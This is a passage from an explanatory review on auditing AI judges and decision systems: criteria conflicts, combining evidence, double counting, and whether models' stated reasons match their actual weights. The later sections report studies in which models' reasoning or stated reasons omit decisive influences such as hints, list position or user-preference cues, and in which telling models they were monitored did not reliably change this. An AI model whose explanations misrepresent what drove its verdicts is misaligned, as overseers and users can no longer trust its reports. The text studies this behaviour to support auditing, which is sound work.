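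MultiPref also shows that an explicit rule for combining criteria cannot fix disagreement over how the answers compare on each criterion. For 23 of the pairs, four human raters had agreed on which answer was better on each of three criteria, and different criteria favoured different answers. GPT-6.1-sol, with the Pareto rule in its prompt, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements of these pairs. In all 16, its own criterion scores did not conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from the raters' judgements.

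### Auditing support, premises and agreement separately

Pan and colleagues propose identified-first evaluation, which asks separately whether the rubric supports the verdict, what premise someone added if it does not, and whether the verdict matches the judgement of the people it is meant to represent. An overall accuracy figure combines the three, so a judge that often agrees with people can score well even if it makes trade-offs that nobody approved.

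The linear programs test whether the declared criteria support a verdict. When they leave a comparison open and the application needs a winner, someone adds a premise that narrows the set of permitted weightings. One such premise is equal weights, which give the same result as a majority vote when options are compared on each criterion only as better, worse or equal. The evaluator records the premise and reruns the test so that anyone can see which verdicts depend on it.

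A premise can also come from examples. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four conflicts the rater had already judged and kept only the weightings that agreed with those choices. This decided 110 more of the raters' 4,847 later comparisons. The rater had a strict preference in 106 of those 110, and the new verdict went against it in 16 (15%). For two raters, no permitted weighting agreed with all of their earlier choices.

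*Not All Criteria Matter* uses an LLM to judge, for each prompt, which criterion in every pair is more important, or whether neither is. The method encodes each judgement as a fixed ratio, so the LLM never has to estimate how much more important a criterion is. This records the trade-off, but the trade-off comes from the LLM rather than the rubric's author.

The MultiPref audit shows why agreement with people needs its own check. Each rater compared two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to a rater's own criterion scores, then to the average scores of the other three raters, and compared both results with that rater's overall preference. On the same 2,707 comparisons, the rule's result contradicted the rater's preference 16 times (0.6%) with the rater's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) with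 the others' average scores. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar result (29.9% on 2,175 comparisons), so averaging did not cause the gap.

That comparison involved no machine judge and used the same rule both times. A formula that follows the rubric perfectly can therefore disagree with a particular person more than a quarter of the time only because someone else scored the criteria. The 0.6% may also make the rubric look better than it is, because a halo effect in the rater's own scores would produce the same near-perfect fit.

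### The cost of deferral

A judge that withholds a verdict whenever its criteria conflict is safe but may be of little use. The HUMAINE data gives some idea of how much usefulness is lost. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two anonymous models at once. Participants chose an overall winner and also compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety.

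Pan and colleagues applied several rules to 30,425 of these comparisons. The Pareto rule decided 78.0% of them. They then added the premise that each criterion weighs between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's smallest possible lead is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A wins. If two favour A, one favours B and one is equal, A's smallest possible lead is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the comparison remains undecided. The premise raised the share of decided comparisons by 2.5 percentage points. Equal weights would also decide the two-against-one cases.

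| Pattern of criteria | Comparisons | With a strict human preference | Verdict contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 23,732 | 22,437 | 196 (0.9%) |
| Three against one | 756 | 723 | 28 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, one equal | 2,222 | 2,002 | 263 (13.1%) |

Based on these figures, deferring to people would mean reviewing about eight two-against-one cases for each contradiction prevented, or 27 three-against-one cases. Reviewing the two-against-one cases seems worthwhile when a wrong verdict affects an individual, such as a loan applicant, but hardly worthwhile when the verdicts only go into an average. These 2,222 cases are 8% of the comparisons in the table but contain 54% of the contradictions, so even an auditor who wants a verdict on everything can use them to decide where people should look first.

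Another premise that Pan and colleagues tested lets safety weigh up to 0.55, so it does not settle cases where safety conflicts with the other three criteria. Comparing their totals for the two premises shows that people sided with the lone criterion in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%) when it was safety and in 14 of 498 (2.8%) when it was something else. Safety seemed to carry more weight than the other criteria, but people still went with the other three about 94% of the time. A designer who wants safety to prevail would need to state that in the rubric, because fitting weights to these preferences would not produce that rule.

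Deferral would leave more pairs without a verdict under most other rubrics. HUMAINE has only four criteria, and Petrova and colleagues report that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, which leaves less room for conflict. If ten criteria each independently favoured A, B or neither with equal probability, one answer would dominate in only 3.5% of pairs. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but a long rubric without weights may still settle very few pairs. In training, deferral would also remove the reward signal from pairs where the criteria conflict, which is arguably where guidance is most needed.

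A judge can also return every verdict it rates as reasonable, instead of choosing one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with forced choice. Two raters may both think "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible labels for a comment, yet pick different ones when they have to choose. A judge's agreement with such labels then depends partly on whether it happens to resolve ambiguous cases the same way. In a test of five commercial models on toxicity ratings, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

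### Discretion by design

Sometimes a rubric leaves trade-offs open on purpose, as the Arena-Hard prompt does, and a judge that resolves a conflict between those criteria is working as intended. Brevity may matter a lot in directions to campus and very little in a legal analysis, and no rubric writer can foresee every such case.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) argues by analogy with courts that discretion is unavoidable. Legal principles conflict, as criteria do, and judges have to weigh them. The paper quotes the jurist Aharon Barak's view that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". But judges work with precedent and review, whereas a model can repeat an unexamined choice across millions of conversations. The paper therefore asks developers to measure and document how people and models use discretion.

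In one study, researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o say which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers in two datasets used for safety training. The researchers then estimated each principle's priority from how often human annotators sided with it in a conflict, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They also estimated priorities from GPT-4o's own choices, which ordered 35% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators' choices on one dataset and 25% on the other. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 53% and 16%, respectively. A developer who leaves conflicts to a model should not assume that it will settle them as people would.

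The human choices are also an imperfect standard. When all the principles that weren't neutral favoured the same answer, the annotators still rejected that answer in 28.9% of cases on one dataset and 14.4% on the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would more often call it misreading or ignoring the principles. Some of these cases may also be errors by GPT-4o, which decided what each principle favoured.

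Discretion is easiest to defend when the designers granted it and the judge states its premise and applies it consistently. An auditor can check consistency with the linear programs. If a judge states that correctness outweighs brevity in factual questions, the auditor adds this as a constraint on the permitted weightings and looks for verdicts on other factual questions that contradict it. A simpler test is to swap the order of the answers, since no view about the criteria could justify a different choice after the swap.

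Disagreement between judges can help to locate the gaps in a set of rules and show where to start rewriting them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and compared the answers of 12 models. They then had three LLM judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. All five models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. The researchers inspected such cases and found contradictions and ambiguities in the spec behind them. The three judges agreed only moderately with one another (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), largely because they interpreted the same principles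 differently.

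## Combining evidence that arrives in sequence

There may be no single correct way to balance accuracy against brevity, so a rubric can leave such trade-offs open. But when signals are evidence about a fact, probability theory determines how they should combine. An auditor can therefore test a system against the correct rule even if nobody has stated one.

### Adding log-odds

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant once defaulted on a foreign loan, and the odds are even (1 to 1) before any evidence arrives. A credit agency then reports a default. Such a report is four times as likely if the applicant defaulted than if they did not, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second agency does its own research and makes an equally reliable report of the same default, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

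Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms:

log-odds after = log-odds before + w₁ + w₂ + …, where wᵢ = log [P(eᵢ | true) / P(eᵢ | false)].

Here eᵢ is an item of evidence, and P(eᵢ | true) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true. Statisticians call wᵢ the weight of evidence, which is how much the item should move the verdict. A system may actually give it a different weight. The weight of evidence is often measured in decibans (dB), using ten times the base-10 logarithm. An increase of 1 dB multiplies the odds by about 1.26, and each agency's report has a weight of 6 dB.

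This simple addition works only if the items are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If the second agency merely copied the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the applicant had defaulted. It adds nothing, and the right answer stays at 4 to 1. The general formula for the second item is

w₂ = log [P(e₂ | e₁, true) / P(e₂ | e₁, false)],

which is zero for a copy because both probabilities equal 1.

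Many real reports fall between these two cases, because they share a source without being exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The last column of the table converts the paper's figures into odds, starting from even odds.

| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Worth in independent reports | Resulting odds |
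|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 1.9 to 1 |

A correlation of only 0.3 already removes almost half the value of the reports.

### Weight-of-evidence explanations

The same arithmetic can explain a classifier's decision. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) built a tool that shows the log-odds before any evidence, the weight of evidence from each group of features, and the total. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is log 2. With many possible diagnoses, the tool rules them out in stages. It might first show why the classifier favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, then why it favours flu over other viral diseases.

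The method has one advantage over most attribution methods: it keeps the starting odds separate from the evidence. If only one applicant defaults for every 20 who do not, the starting odds of default are 1 to 20. Two independent reports of a default multiply those odds by 16, giving 16 to 20, a probability of 44%. People often neglect such base rates. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave the tool to ten machine-learning practitioners, most used it successfully, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

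A weakness of these explanations is that when features depend on each other, the credit each one gets depends on their order, because the tool calculates each feature's weight given the features listed before it. If two agencies' reports are copies of each other, whichever is listed first gets 6 dB and the other gets zero. The total is the same in either order. Splitting the total also requires an estimate of how likely each group of features is under each diagnosis, which a classifier that returns only probabilities of diagnoses does not supply.

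### Reordering and duplicating the evidence

The rule for combining evidence leads to two tests that need no access to the system's internals.

An auditor can test the system by changing the order of the evidence. The combined weight of the evidence is the same in any order, even when the items depend on each other, so the verdict should not change. The auditor doesn't need to know how much weight each item deserves, but should repeat one order several times to measure how much the verdict varies when the order stays the same. If the dates of events matter, as in a repayment record, the auditor should shuffle the order of presentation but keep each event's date with it.

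The other test is to add a duplicate, such as a broker's summary of the first agency's report, labelled as a summary. The odds should stay at 4 to 1. A system that raises them to 16 to 1 has counted the same evidence twice. A system that ignored all new evidence would also pass, so the auditor should add an independent report as a control and check that the odds rise.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace each report to one or more original observations and require two sets of reports with the same observations to produce the same log-odds. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on such problems and then tested them. Eight successive relays of existing evidence moved the models' log-odds by an average of 1.01 and 1.11 natural-log units, even though the prompts stated where each report came from. A shift of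 1 takes a probability from 50% to 73%.

As a control, the researchers compared the models' responses to a relayed report and to a new observation with the same author and the same displayed result. The responses differed by only 3% and 7% of the correct amount, so the models barely distinguished a copy from new evidence. The researchers also trained the same original models separately with a different objective that penalised both movement after a relay and wrongly sized updates on new evidence. With that training, the drift was about 90% smaller, and the responses differed by 78% and 77% of the correct amount.

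A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,976 artificial problems, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt gave the reliability and the correlation of the reports, so every problem had an exact answer. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. Counting each source once discards two thirds of the reports and by itself produces an error of 0.044, so both models must have been almost exactly right without the instruction.

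GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases, but its error still fell by 0.014. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. An auditor should measure whether such an instruction brings the verdicts closer to the right answer, because following it can make them worse.

Duplicate evidence is harder to recognise when several AI agents report to another agent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than three separate sources would. Their messages may not show what they share, so the auditor may have to trace how each agent reached its conclusion.

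### Counting letters

Measuring how much each item counts, and not just whether order matters, requires a task with known correct weights. In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), a model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and must say which of two target letters appeared more often. A running total that adds 1 for one target, subtracts 1 for the other and ignores everything else gives the answer, so every target letter should have the same weight wherever it appears.

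The basic version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Other versions had 20 or 60 letters, a different margin, or distractors for about a fifth of the letters. The researchers inserted "WAIT" as the model's reply after every letter except the last. Starting from the same history, the model then answered either directly or after written reasoning. Seven models judged 200 sequences in each version.

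To find the weight of each position, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the verdicts:

y ≈ b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₄₀·x₄₀.

Here y is the model's final score for one target letter minus its score for the other, and xᵢ is +1, −1 or 0 depending on which letter appeared at position i. The fit used ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights to limit random variation when estimating 40 weights from at most 200 sequences. A model that counts correctly would have 40 equal weights.

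The direct answers were far from that. On average, the first letter had a slightly raised weight, most of the sequence had very little, and the last letters had by far the most. Xue and colleagues also scored each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right letter, so lower is better and a 50/50 guess scores 0.69. The average score was close to 0.69 throughout and worse in five of the seven versions. Most answers could still have been right, because the measure penalises confident errors heavily. Longer sequences made the direct answers worse, even though the margin grew from two letters to six.

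Written reasoning improved the scores at every length and margin, and it made the weights nearly equal. The models did this by going back over the letters and writing down counts, at least in the examples inspected. The reasoning grew much more with the number of letters than with the difficulty of the decision.

Feedback did not teach the models to count without reasoning. In a separate experiment, each model played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, answered directly, and learned after each game whether it had been right. Over the ten games, its answers became worse, and it grew more confident, concentrating its probability on fewer options. It also gave more weight to the last letter. The feedback may not be the cause, because the conversation was also growing longer, and the share of the models' final attention that reached the current game's letters fell from 4.5% to 3.8%.

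A similar problem might affect judges that grade many items in one conversation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. *AMEL* (2026) had three small models judge 21 items in sequence, and the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth item. However, the items ran from clear yeses to clear noes, so an accurate judge would have shown much the same rise. When the items were interleaved, the models leaned towards "no" overall but did not drift as the sequence went on.

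### Attention and weight

When a language model produces a word, its attention mechanism assigns each earlier piece of text a share that helps determine how much information flows from it. Xue and colleagues recorded these shares, which people sometimes read as a measure of what the model relied on, at the final step for four of the seven models. The shares did not match the weights. Attention to the letters was concentrated at the two ends of the sequence with or without written reasoning, while the weights were lopsided in the direct answers and nearly equal after reasoning.

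A signal can affect the verdict even if the model ignores it at the final step, because that step is only the last part of the calculation. Suppose a model has written "22 E, 18 H" in its reasoning. At the final step it can attend to those two numbers and not to the seventeenth letter. But if that letter had been an H instead of an E, the counts would have been 21 and 19, so the letter still had its full weight in the verdict. A model that attends only to the last letter could also be weighting all the letters equally, if it had stored a running count there. To learn how much a signal counts, an auditor has to change it and see whether the verdict changes.

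In the examples the researchers examined, the final step attended partly to the written counts. They take this as a sign that reasoning builds a count that direct answers lack. The evidence is only suggestive, because they selected the examples and did not test whether altering the written counts would alter the answers. They also did not check whether the network already contained a running count when it answered directly, in which case reasoning might only have made that count easier to use.

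### Order and repetition in realistic evidence

Two studies applied similar tests to evidence that people actually use. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from published biology experiments and asked for the probability of a related hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. An experiment that the models did not see had shown whether the hypothesis was true.

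In the order test, the researchers placed one strong supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among nine neutral ones, in 768 cases. They subtracted the average log-odds for the three later positions from the log-odds for the first. In the addition test, they paired a supporting result with a mirror image that counted equally against the hypothesis, and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects.

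| Model | First position minus later ones | Departure from addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | +0.20 dB | 2.87 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |

The order effects in the two frontier models are tiny. A shift of −0.27 dB lowers a probability of 50% to about 48.5%, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is indistinguishable from zero. The departures from addition are harder to judge. For Qwen3 answering directly, the departure is 7.54 dB, a factor of almost six in the odds, which is clearly too much. But addition is the right standard only if the two results are independent given the hypothesis, and two opposite results from otherwise identical experiments might not be.

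A system can also combine evidence consistently and still misjudge how strong each item is. Igoe and colleagues checked whether a given change in a model's log-odds matched the change in how often the hypotheses were true. Every model updated too much, and Qwen3's direct updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both tests in the table, but its probabilities were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained as a classifier made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest order effect, 1.01 dB. Auditors therefore need to test consistency and accuracy separately.

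*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests how repeated sources affect models' answers. Naphade collected 15,058 web passages on 1,635 controversial yes/no questions and, on 200 of them, gave models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answer. The passages were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

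| Model | Distinct passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

If the models were discounting repetition, the paraphrases should have been less persuasive than the distinct passages. Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus. That may be partly right, but cleaner text could explain some of the gap, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct passages came straight from web pages and included text such as a bibliography entry. A fairer test would also paraphrase the distinct passages. The models are old by now, and Llama-3.1-70B favoured distinct passages when it started with one passage on each side.

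Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average, which seems to contradict the letter-counting result. This may be because Naphade asked for reasoning after the model had answered, whereas Xue and colleagues had it reason first. In the biology tests, reasoning reduced Qwen3's order effect by about 0.5 dB, which is consistent with the letter-counting result.

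The bias found in letter counting carries over less well. There, direct answers gave the last letters too much weight, but in the biology test Qwen3's direct answers gave slightly more weight to a result that came first. Naphade also found a small advantage for the first position. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting it came first. The letters arrived over 40 turns rather than in a single prompt, as ten documents might, and the largest model tested on letter counting used only 12 billion parameters at a time. An auditor should not assume that a frontier model, or even the same model with a different prompt, gives more weight to recent evidence.

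The method is easier to transfer. If a bank's system reads 24 months of repayment records, an auditor can vary each month's record independently, fit one weight per month and plot the weights. Equal weights may not be correct, because a payment missed last month may predict default better than one missed two years ago. The auditor would compare the fitted weights with the bank's stated policy, or with how well each month predicts default.

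## Asking the system how it weighed the evidence

An auditor can also ask a language model how it weighs the signals. This takes a few requests instead of thousands, and the answer may include a signal that the auditor never thought to measure. But the model's account can sound sensible without being true, so the auditor needs to check it against something else, and the fitted weights are the obvious choice.

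### Comparing reported and fitted weights

The auditor first obtains fitted weights by policy capturing, then asks the system to state its weights. These questions go in new requests that do not show the earlier verdicts, because a model that could see the verdicts might infer its weights from them, as an outsider would. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between the fitted and stated weights.

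A high correlation between the reported and fitted weights can hide an important error. Suppose a language model replaced the loan screen and, when asked how it weighed the evidence, gave 40 points out of 100 to income, 40 to repayment history and 20 to low debt. The weights in the additive fit are 25, 35 and 0. The correlation is 0.96, yet the report is wrong about low debt. An applicant who believed it might pay off a loan early and gain nothing. An auditor should therefore also compare the weights one by one, especially those that ought to be zero.

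A high correlation can also come from common sense. Many texts about lending explain that repayment history matters, so a model trained on them will probably rely on repayment history and also report that it does. Another model could give the same answer without judging any applications. To test whether a model has information about how it weighs evidence, researchers have to give it weights that can't be guessed from common knowledge.

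### Weights chosen at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. They invented 100 characters who each made a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character compared two options on the same five attributes every time. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The character preferred whichever option had the larger weighted sum.

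The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. These examples showed the options and the preferred one, but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to fit weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

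The researchers asked each model ten times per character to imagine making a choice and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, then averaged the ten answers to get the reported weights. As a control, they asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. If common sense were enough to guess the weights, the original models would have done well too.

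The researchers then fine-tuned the models a second time to report their weights. They trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, so the models had to use whatever preferences they already associated with, for example, Jean Valjean buying cereal. The table shows how well each set of reports correlated with the fitted weights.

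| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained only to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The control shows that common sense explains very little of the 0.54 and 0.50 correlations. Both are still modest. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variance in the fitted weights. Some of the remaining variance is estimation error, because 50 choices do not determine five weights exactly.

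The results for new characters matter most to an auditor, because real systems don't have random weights installed before an audit. They are also the hardest to interpret. The weights were not random, so common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale properly, such as by giving price a negative number when they prefer the cheaper option. That would improve the correlation without improving the models' knowledge of how they weigh the evidence.

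### Accurate reports and caused reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a system's report faithful if it matches the system's choices, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Suppose a lender's model relies mainly on repayment history and reports this, but only because its training text describes lenders that way. The report is faithful but not grounded. If the lender retrained the model to ignore repayment history, the report would stay the same and become false.

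If the weights are random, a model can't use common sense to report them accurately, but an accurate report still doesn't prove that the report is grounded in how the model chooses. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the model on choices might, as a side effect, have made it tend to report the right weights without drawing on any information about how it chooses.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports. They then compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in training. In the later version, the fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.92, up from 0.82, and the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.83, up from about 0.25. A model can thus follow a rule quite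 well long before it can describe it.

Other models behaved differently. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers do not know why. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, only some training runs produced accurate reports, and those appeared without the delay. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model accurately reports how it weighs evidence because a similar model or an earlier version did.

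The researchers then looked for a sign of grounding inside the network. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but the first started from the earlier version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the second from the later version. Both chose well, but the first model's reports correlated with its choices at less than 0.3, while the second's correlated at more than 0.9.

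For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two lists of estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the components have the same relative importance in both tasks and 0 when the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In a follow-up test, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share.

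This is good evidence that accurate reporting and shared components go together in this setting, but it does not give auditors a test for a single model, because the two groups' similarity scores overlapped. Every accurate reporter also started from the later version and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions could explain part of the gap. Comparing characters within one version avoids that problem, but across the 100 characters that the earlier version had learned, similarity correlated only weakly with report accuracy (0.20, or 4% of the variance).

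### Stated and revealed preferences

Most audits concern the preferences a model already has. Economists would call these revealed when they come from the model's choices and stated when they come from its answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tested such preferences with pairs of options described by four attributes, such as two drugs that differ in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. As noted earlier, named and fitted drivers had a 61.0% match. The match was almost the same, at 61.3%, when the model was asked in a new request to score the importance of each attribute separately.

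In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice, and naming the slightly weaker one is hardly a false report. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, the named attribute differed from the one with the largest fitted contribution 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gap.

When the fitted formula and the model's own account pointed to different attributes, the formula was the better guide, though the attributes the model named also mattered. The researchers tested this in 314 such cases by removing one attribute from both options and asking the model to choose again. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model named.

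*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) used more realistic options, asking 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. The researchers randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews and other attributes, as well as its place in the list. They then ranked the attributes by their effect on the recommendations and by how often the reasons mentioned them. The two rankings correlated at 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the model. With only eight attributes to rank, a single model's correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the mismatches on particular attributes are more informative.

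Guest rating and price dominated the choices, and the models' stated reasons largely misrepresented how much other factors mattered. Brand appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons but accounted for only 2.0% of the total influence on recommendations across the models. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% but rarely appeared in the reasons. List position accounted for 4.1% and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons, although being listed first raised a hotel's chances with Gemini 2.0 Flash by about 26 percentage points. One would expect these omissions if the models were giving reasons that a person would find sensible, since a traveller might well choose a hotel for its brand but would be unlikely to defend choosing it because it was first in the list.

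Comparisons between general principles and particular choices are harder to interpret. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each followed by concrete cases. They measured the deviation as

D = |Pr(principle in the concrete cases) − Pr(principle in the general answers)|.

The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, some of the deviations may not be inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the concrete cases a car must hit two people to save five. Someone could accept the first and reject the second without contradiction. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, which is about people rather than the model's own preferences.

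### How well people know their own weights

Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people, too, have only partial insight into how they weigh evidence, and that estimates of this insight depend on the method. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have influenced them. These explanations can be right, but they are wrong when the actual influence is something unexpected. The hotel audit fits this description too.

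Chen and colleagues studied people's ratings of AI answers and found that concrete comments matched the ratings better than general priorities did. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, but the priorities people stated in the survey did not predict that weight. People who said they valued an attribute favoured answers from models that others had rated highly on it, but not answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of it.

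The last result also points to a risk in audits of AI judges. If a judge reports that it rewards clarity and the auditor's regression measures clarity by sentence length, the regression may not match the report even when the report is true. The experiments with characters and drugs avoid this problem because the attributes appear in the prompt as labelled values.

Plunkett and colleagues say the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. After training, their models reached 0.74 and 0.75. This doesn't show that models and people have equal insight, because the human figure isn't typical and the tasks were different.

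### Signals that the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can read it without asking for a separate explanation. Unlike a later explanation, this reasoning can influence the verdict. However, it may not mention everything that influenced the verdict.

The standard test adds a signal that should not count. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and concluded that the rate varies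 systematically with the model's architecture, its training and the kind of hint. A rate measured for one model and one hint is therefore a poor estimate for another model or hint.

An auditor has to read many samples of a system's reasoning to find a hidden signal that rarely appears there. Suppose an improper signal decides one verdict in ten and appears in the reasoning for a quarter of those cases. Only 2.5% of the samples would then include it, and the auditor would have to read about 120 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Adding the signal to some cases and comparing the verdicts would probably reveal it sooner.

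The rates also need a correction for chance. Suppose a model picks answer B in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it. A quarter of the B answers in the hinted runs would then have occurred anyway, so their reasoning need not mention the hint. Even a model that mentioned the hint whenever it was decisive would score only 75%. The experimenter can estimate this effect by running each question many times with and without the hint.

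Hints from a professor are also unlike most of the improper signals in real use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning mentions tailoring the answer to the user. It uses 5,000 prompts that reveal something about the user's preferences, plus 100 that do not. The information comes from sources such as emails, Slack messages or browser history, and appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as a direct summary or as raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had different effects on different models and did not reliably make the reasoning more complete.

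### Resampling one sentence

A text can also contain reasons that had no effect on the verdict. To test a particular sentence, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it writes something else in that place. They discard replacements that mean much the same as the original and compare the final answers. For a yes/no verdict, the effect of the sentence can be written as

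effect = Pr(yes | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − Pr(yes | reasoning before it).

Suppose a model assessing a loan approves it in 50 of 100 continuations, but in 20 of 100 after it writes "Her income is too irregular". The sentence lowers the approval rate by 0.30, with a margin of error of about 0.13, so it clearly affects the decision. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take many more runs.

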